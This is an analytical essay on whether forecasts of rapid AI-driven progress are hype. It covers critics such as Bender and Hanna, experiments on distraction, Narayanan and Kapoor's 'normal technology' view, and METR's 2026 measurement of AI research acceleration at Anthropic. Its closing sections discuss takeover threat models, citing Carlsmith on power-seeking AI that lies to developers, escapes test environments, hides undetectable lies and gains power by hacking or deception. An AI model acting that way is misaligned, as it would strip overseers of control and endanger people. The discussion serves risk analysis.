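People who want AI sooner and people who want it later mostly agree that it could bring very rapid progress. Other critics think both groups are repeating a sales pitch. They argue that the forecast is false, that warnings based on it advertise the product, and that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Any of these claims could be right without the others. For example, a true forecast might still help a company sell shares.

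### Criti-hype and *The AI Con*

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 blog post for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but presents them as a threat. For example, if a firm tells advertisers that its software can make people buy anything, a critic who warns that the software will destroy free will has repeated the firm's claim without checking it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to fears that AI will fire nuclear missiles or turn everyone into paperclips.

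Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist formerly on Google's ethical AI team, make a fuller case in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy presented as mathematics, and call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" to keep people focused on imaginary scenarios.

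They contrast those scenarios with wrongful arrests that had already happened in Detroit. In 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a theft. Three years later, after another false match, police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant, although the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

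Bender and Hanna argue that frightening stories sell AI as well as hopeful ones do, because both make its builders look almost godlike. They trace this hype to the 1950s, when AI researchers made huge claims on little evidence to win Cold War defence money. Much more money is at stake now. In the second quarter of 2024, AI and machine-learning companies received $27.1 billion in venture capital, nearly half of all such investment.

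### Whether the warnings are advertising

Leaders of AI companies have helped spread the warnings. In May 2023 several of them signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't commit them to any specific action. A writer for Flux wonders why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat requires much less of AI companies than dealing with present harms.

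An AI company's motive to exaggerate makes its claims weak evidence, but it is not evidence that they are false. Suppose someone thinks the forecast of rapid progress has a 30% chance of being right, and that AI companies would make it with 90% probability whether or not it was right, because it attracts investors. Hearing a company make the forecast should then leave the estimate at 30%. If companies would still make the forecast with 90% probability when it was right, but with only 60% probability when it was wrong, hearing it should raise the estimate to 39%.

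The premise of rapid acceleration is also older than the AI companies, and some of those who warn most loudly want to stop the technology altogether. Greg Colbourn, for example, wants a moratorium, so he is unlikely to be promoting superintelligence.

These replies do not answer Vinsel's complaint about method, which concerns whether a writer has checked the claim. The complaint applies more to some writers on AI risk than to others. Aschenbrenner relied partly on what colleagues at AI companies told him. MacAskill and Moorhouse published the steps of their own calculation, so readers can check them for errors.

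People can also question the sceptics' motives. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to a well-known essay that expects AI to change society slowly, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The reply's author admits to wanting this too. That wish may explain why the essay is widely read, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

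A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that rich countries' fear of extinction steers investment in ways that hurt poorer countries, while misinformation already does damage in places such as Kenya.

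According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel made a related complaint in 2024, that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often study hyped inventions that few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now. Superintelligence clearly fits that description, but chatbots no longer do, because many people now use them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT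 to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. After the first experiment, the researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about each. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested.

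| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the last three rows contains a negative number, whereas all three would if extinction stories distracted people. That fall, of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Half the May sample was British and none of the June sample was, so the stories may affect British readers differently, but nothing else in the published results suggests distraction.

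People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that this is normal, and that people who worry about one danger of AI tend to worry about the others. It also points out that Hoes called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she probably wasn't trying to help the people who hold them.

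The experiments test only part of the charge, however, because participants read extra headlines without having to choose between issues. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may have no room for one about Robert Williams, and a senator who spends an afternoon on p(doom) has less time for facial recognition. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her experiments cannot show whether it has done so in parliaments or among funders.

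Extinction stories may not distract the public for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built on them had not produced lasting mobilisation. People tend to avoid thinking about death, and they find exponential growth hard to imagine. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Whether exposing hype is enough

Some critics on the left think it is a mistake to focus on hype at all. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't. They agree that there is plenty of it, but argue that eliminating all of it would solve hardly any of the problems, because AI can serve harmful political projects even when it works badly.

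Blix and Glimmer give examples of such projects. Far-right movements use AI to flood public debate with images and text whose makers don't care whether any of it is true. The US State Department uses it to search social media for reasons to cancel visas. The software will sometimes flag the wrong people, but Blix and Glimmer think that suits a government that wants more deportations and wants everyone to watch what they say, because unpredictable errors frighten more people than accurate targeting would.

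The third project is to lower wages. Bender and Hanna treat claims that AI will soon replace workers as advertising. Blix and Glimmer reply that the advertising is aimed at investors and employers, and that workers hear it as a threat. An employer who can credibly say that staff are replaceable can pay them less, even if the replacement is worse. A licensed therapist, for example, might end up supervising ten chat windows at once. Blix and Glimmer compare such replacements to cheap furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of the market without matching the quality of earlier products.

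This is a good answer to anyone comforted by the thought that AI is "only hype". It also makes Blix and Glimmer's position similar to that of some preparedness writers, though both sides might dislike the comparison. Davidson and his colleagues fear that AI of moderate ability could help a leader seize power, and Blix and Glimmer call AI "a weapon in the hands of the powerful".

But they go too far when they treat the technical question as mostly irrelevant. How far wages fall depends on how good the cheap substitute is, and a system that can't help anyone build a biological weapon is much less dangerous than one that can, whatever political project it serves.

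### AI as normal technology

Readers often group the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the critics of hype, partly because their newsletter used to be called *AI Snake Oil*. They share Bender and Hanna's distrust of p(doom). The list of their essays in *At a glance* includes one from 2024 arguing that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. But they deny that they are AI sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too.

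Their theory divides the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is the slowest. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan illustrates this with steam-powered factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could bring power to any point on the floor, which let owners rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

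Narayanan also says businesses hold back because AI agents are unreliable. An agent that is 70% accurate might always succeed at 70% of its tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at any of them. A business can automate with the first kind of agent but not the second, and the usual tests don't distinguish them. His team found that reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose dramatically.

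He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work in software engineering, so even if AI did that part instantly, the work would still take about two-thirds as long. Radiology shows why forecasters should be cautious. A decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but there are now more of them, and they use AI enthusiastically.

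This theory disputes the forecast of rapid change without saying that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had become more sympathetic to the theory after a disappointing OpenAI release that they had misunderstood it. They wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in the theory. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption can test the main claim.

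By July 2026 Narayanan had added the condition that the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, because he thinks people confuse four different things, none of which automatically brings about the others: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Even if an AI designed its own successor, new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which he says often take 10 to 15 years. Amodei disagrees with him more about medicine than about computers, because Amodei thinks trials could be much shorter if drugs worked better.

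Narayanan also rejects a national race to AGI, because a country gains little from reaching a milestone first if the economic benefits depend on decades of reorganisation. This objection is strong against the economic case for a race but weaker against Aschenbrenner's military case, since an army at war may reorganise much faster than a law firm.

### Resilience and its weak point

Slow adoption offers little protection against people who misuse AI, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Kapoor and Narayanan say this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and they base their argument about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

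They oppose what they call nonproliferation, restricting which models companies may release to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Rivals can match the best models within months, so the restrictions would have to keep getting harsher, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people to find software flaws, help schools and hospitals test their own defences, and make sure that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders, all of which help wherever the threat comes from.

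Their main precedent is software that automatically finds security flaws. It has been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders have gained more from it than attackers, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems. They admit that the early internet was much rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

Resilience has a weakness under Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory. A hospital that needs better defences has to buy them, train its staff and change its routines, and they expect that process to be slow. If attackers can skip it and defenders can't, rapid progress in AI helps attackers first. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the same slow institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for this kind of work, and they think governments that don't invest in resilience will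 be forced into restrictions. Modest restrictions and resilience can work together, though, because a few months' delay in releasing a model could give hospitals time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for voluntary testing before release.

They oppose extraordinary measures but not ordinary regulation. A review in Jotwell points out that their argument is compatible with laws on deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs, the harms that worry Bender and Hanna.

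### How the factual case has aged

In their book, finished in late 2024, Bender and Hanna described chatbots as machines for producing plausible-sounding text and wrote that claims of an approaching science-fiction world "have little basis in reality". *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer checked every step of the proof, and text that only sounds plausible does not pass such a check.

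The proof also made one of Narayanan's doubts out of date within four months. He had said in July that AI seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, though he called his explanations hypotheses. The Riemann hypothesis is too important to count as a minor exception. He could still reply that he expected AI to do best where answers are easiest to verify, as they are in mathematics.

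He and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction looks less secure too, because chatbots have matched or beaten people in persuasion experiments, although changing someone's opinion is not the same as getting them to act against their interests.

Other parts of the critics' case have held up better. "AI" is still a label for very different technologies, as Bender and Hanna complain, and a proof in number theory is no reason to trust software that picks suspects from photographs. Such a proof also doesn't show that AI can do research whose results are hard to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The newsletter post about the study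 is titled *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since.

Narayanan's doubts about what counts as scientific progress now seem, if anything, more persuasive. He argues that science exists to produce human understanding as well as answers, so AI that delivers only answers has not really sped it up. Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000, which is still far more than a mathematician would normally read to follow an argument. But a drug that works is progress for patients even if nobody understands how AI found it.

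## What measurements show about AI's acceleration of research

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, and an outside group went inside one of them to check. Preparedness writers and critics of hype now have data to argue about, but most of it concerns AI research. The evidence about other sciences is mostly striking single results, and medicines and productivity statistics change too slowly to show much effect yet.

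### Two years of AI progress in one

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear criteria for success.

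Their main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research group Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

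METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (the old pace of 1, plus 80% of the 0.9 increase). Some of them wrote *AI 2027*, and they calculate that this is five months ahead of that story's schedule. They now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows the work down, AI systems will probably become good enough at research in 2027 that a company would prefer them to the best human team working without AI.

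*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread that continued after METR's report, suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. OpenAI's models accounted for most of that jump, while the scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster only in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. The difference in timing could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, some of which had already sped up.

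METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It credits AI mainly with the pace since then, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. More data could help settle this, because a single change in training method should raise the rate of progress once, whereas AI that helps more with each generation should raise it every year.

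### What outsiders cannot check

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but readers have to take it on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how quickly algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted this material on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

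Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR employee on the project had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in ability with no lasting change in the pace of progress. Scores from unreleased internal models make that reading much harder to defend. If he is right, people outside AI companies will tend to notice an acceleration late.

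Anthropic's account was more modest than METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private report that METR read. The central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

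Anthropic's estimate of less than a twofold speedup is evidence against the theory that AI companies always exaggerate, but the company had a reason to stay below two. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock-market filing that it had now met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

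### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers regularly report how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at this number. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from work records, chat messages and documents from July and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is one step below full autonomy, meaning Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously,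 but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

Claude therefore graded its own contribution, using records that outsiders cannot see, though Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figure. Even an exact figure would not show how much faster the research goes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the index weights each task by human working time. If that means the time a task would take without AI, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

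OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete delegated research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

But OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and that alone could raise the success rate. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of the tasks researchers delegate are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 72%, the success rate rises to 46%, although the agents are no better. OpenAI's agents have almost certainly improved, but the published figures do not separate that improvement from the change in tasks.

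OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured agents' success on tasks earlier that year. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

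Those measures are rising very quickly. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and in October the figure was $2,400. But spending on agents is an input, and so is the amount of code they write, because agents may write longer code than people would or build things nobody would otherwise have bothered to build. Researchers told OpenAI that agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed from the development of the model GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

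### Why a doubling is not a tenfold speed-up

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a three-step calculation to argue that Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done.

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. She allows for uncertainty and uses two to three.
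2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people would supply without AI.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold. OpenAI's researchers answered a different question, and their answers suggest a smaller effect. The median respondent in a survey of 101 of them would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If a team with 60% of its people and good agents does as much as the full team without them, each person is doing about 1.7 times as much. The two companies may have very different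 tools, but it is also quite possible that nobody is good at estimating the speed-up.

If Cotra is right, researchers at Anthropic may work ten times as fast while AI improves only twice as fast, because computing power does not speed up with them. A reader could easily and wrongly conclude from their experience that the acceleration premise has come true. Other sciences depend on more inputs that AI does not speed up, including patients, living cells and large instruments. A tenfold speedup in scientists' thinking would therefore also speed up progress in those fields by less than tenfold, though nobody has measured how much less.

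The doubling also describes how fast AI is improving, whereas the speed of science depends on how good AI already is. If models needed another 60 points on some index before they could do a scientist's whole job, they would get there in four years at 15 points a year and in two years at 30. The faster pace would bring any scientific speed-up closer, but it doesn't show how large that speed-up would be. METR's estimate is therefore evidence about when very capable AI will arrive and how fast it will improve, and only indirectly about whether a century of progress could happen in a decade.

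Scientists outside the AI companies report much smaller gains. Those surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would let them do about 1.2 times as much work in a forty-hour week.

### Mathematics and physics

Mathematics has the most impressive results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 also settled a generalised version for a wider family of functions. Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The community that maintains Lean, the language in which a computer checked the proof, certified it the next day after several independent checks.

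A single theorem is evidence about the rate of progress, though it cannot establish that rate. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. People solved one of them in the following 25 years. At that pace, the chance of at least one solution in any given year is about 4%, and at ten times that pace it is about 33%. A solution in 2026 is therefore about eight times as likely if AI has sped up work on such problems tenfold than if nothing has changed, which makes it good evidence of acceleration on famous mathematical problems. It is weaker evidence for mathematics as a whole, because AI companies chose those problems as showpieces and spent heavily on them.

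In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they regard solving problems as only a proxy for the real aim, understanding, and think AI companies' race to solve famous problems harms the field. In their view, a tenfold rise in the number of theorems would not mean ten times as much mathematical progress. Preparedness writers care more about whether somebody can use a theorem, so the two groups would need different data to decide whether mathematics has sped up.

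Checking also takes time when results are not in a form a computer can verify. On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised fourteen of the manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A count made on the day of release would have been too high, although a correction within a day is very quick for academic publishing.

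In physics, Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations for *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026). Each would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes.

People had already solved these problems, however, so the test measures ability and adds little to physics. Someone also had to work out which calculation was worth doing and state it precisely. If that takes most of a physicist's time, faster calculation helps less than the test results suggest. But it might help more, because physicists could try hundreds of calculations that nobody would previously have spent a day on.

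Companies' collections of success stories are a poor guide to how often AI helps scientists. OpenAI described its case studies of scientists using GPT-5 as "curated illustrations", not a systematic sample. In January, OpenAI (2026) quoted Kevin Weil, who then led its science work, as saying that science seemed to be "entering a new acceleration phase", judging by how quickly researchers were adopting AI and how good their results were. Rapid adoption shows that scientists find the tools useful, but showing that science has accelerated would require comparing its current output with its earlier output.

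### Medicines and productivity

New medicines are the benefit that matters most to people concerned about the harm of delay, and the early evidence about them is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% succeeded in the second phase, which is the first real test of whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, though few of the drugs had got that far. If these rates held up, a drug's overall chance of reaching patients would about double.

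One of the more advanced candidates is rentosertib, a drug intended to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped researchers choose its target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients (Xu et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025), lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, so it mostly justifies a larger one.

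Drug approvals in 2026 are weak evidence about the AI of 2026. If trials take 10 to 15 years, as Narayanan says they often do, a drug approved this year began trials between 2011 and 2016, before large language models existed. The decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast has also not begun, since AI does not yet match human research effort, so a slow year for approvals is not evidence against their forecast and the mathematical results do not confirm it.

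Productivity statistics are also uninformative because growth in total factor productivity swings with recessions and recoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it is about 1.25% in a normal year. If the swings had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and AI doubled the growth rate to 2.5%, economists would need about six years of data before the difference was twice its standard error. A tenfold rise, to about 13%, would be obvious in the first year. So the statistics can rule out a tenfold speed-up today, which hardly anyone claims, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

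### What tenfold compression would look like

If technology as a whole began to advance ten times as fast, several ordinary statistics would change beyond recognition.

| Sign | Ordinary pace | Ten times the pace | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a technology that normally gets 10% cheaper each year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 65% a year | Once factories adopt the new designs |
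| New drugs approved in the United States | About 50 a year | About 500 a year | After trials, so soon if Amodei is right about them and after a decade or more if Narayanan is |
| Total factor productivity | Grows 1.25% a year | Grows about 13% a year | Last, once businesses have reorganised |

All three would arrive too late to help a government that wants to prepare, so earlier signs matter more. One is the share of drugs that pass the second phase of trials. The short trials that Amodei expects depend on drugs that work much better, so this share should rise well above 40%. If it doesn't rise, his faster schedule for medicine is doubtful, even if AI proposes many more molecules.

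Another early sign is the backlog of untested ideas. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues found that it had grown, as one would expect if AI speeds up thinking but not experiments. In a real technology explosion, laboratories would have to catch up, so the backlog should stop growing even while AI produces more ideas than ever. Faster results would also be much stronger evidence if they appeared in fields that no AI company had picked for a demonstration, such as soil science or cement chemistry.

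The premise would be in serious doubt if these early signs still looked normal five years after AI became able to do almost all the thinking in research and companies could afford to run many copies of it. The test may come sooner for AI research itself. If AI is compounding its own progress, as Cotra fears, Anthropic's index should rise at noticeably more than twice its old rate during 2027. If it settles at about twice the old rate, nostalgebraist's explanation will look more plausible than it does now.

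## Which catastrophe arguments need rapid scientific progress

AI research has probably sped up, but nobody has shown that science as a whole has, and it may never speed up. Even if AI learned to do almost all the thinking in research, slow experiments could keep new drugs, materials and weapons arriving at their present rate. Many warnings about AI would still apply then, because they depend on what AI can do or how fast AI itself improves.

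The table covers nine dangers at three speeds of scientific progress. It assumes AI is equally capable at each speed, so only the pace of science differs. The figures are illustrative.

| Danger | Science at today's pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Speed that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control or kills everyone | Remains | Remains | Remains, and AI could invent weapons sooner | AI's own improvement |
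| People gradually lose influence to AI | Remains | Remains | Remains, with laws further behind | Adoption of AI |
| AI helps someone turn known biology into a weapon | Remains | Remains, with better defences | Remains, with better defences | AI's own improvement |
| A few people seize power with AI | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Grows, because robot armies come sooner | AI's own improvement |
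| War breaks out as a rival overtakes the leading power | Overtaking takes 18 years | 6 years | 2 years | Growth of military power |
| Somebody invents a weapon that could devastate civilisation | 2% chance within ten years | 6% | 18% | Progress in particular fields |
| Industry can build ten times as many warheads | In 78 years | In 27 years | In 9 years | Industrial growth |
| The first country in space claims its resources | Decades to agree on rules | Less time | Perhaps only a few years | Industrial growth |
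| Several crises overlap | Two or more under way 6% of the time | 34% | 91% | Technology in general |

### Power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument for AI takeover into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help carry them out, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. The worry is that a system with the wrong goals would seek power over people.

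| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
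| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

None of the six steps mentions the speed of science. Faster progress could make the first step more likely, because the step has a deadline. But someone already certain that such AI is coming would raise that step's probability from 65% to 100%, which increases the total only to about 8%.

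Carlsmith also does not assume an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump in AI's abilities, or one developer getting far ahead of the others. But he thinks rapid AI progress would make mistakes harder to correct. Weak systems that lie to their developers or break out of test environments give people a warning while such systems can still be controlled. If much stronger systems follow within months, people have little time to learn from the warning.

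His steps give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose rapid AI progress raised the fourth probability to 80% and the fifth to 60%, while slow progress lowered them to 50% and 25%. The overall risk would be 9.5% in the fast case and 2.5% in the slow one. Even the slow case would leave a risk that most people would find unacceptable in any other technology.

Carlsmith gives reasons not to rely on warnings even if AI improves slowly. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they cannot detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people would notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. And some developers may carry on despite warnings. With climate change, for example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, yet emissions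 remain a problem.

Other precedents are more hopeful. The United States cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and scientists have largely left human cloning alone. In September, an attack by a swarm of AI agents served as a warning that helped persuade Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, to call for a slower pace. It is not yet clear how much the industry will slow down.

Slow scientific progress would make it harder for a power-seeking AI to invent new weapons, which takes laboratories and time. But Carlsmith lists many other ways such an AI could gain power, including hacking into computers, making or stealing money, getting people to work for it through payment or deception, and taking over automated factories.

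The expectation of rapid scientific progress may matter more than the progress itself. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees would design vaccines in return for food, but some would seize power if they had the chance. During a pandemic, it would be very hard to leave them locked up. Similarly, people who expected AI to deliver a century of medical progress in a decade would be under great pressure to use a system they did not fully trust.

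### Thresholds and endpoints

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more confident of disaster than Carlsmith, but they agree with him that disaster does not require sudden progress. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AI only has to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, on the same site, says their predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways". They allow that AI could become truly dangerous within six months, or that the field could stall for six years and then take another six to develop the missing idea.

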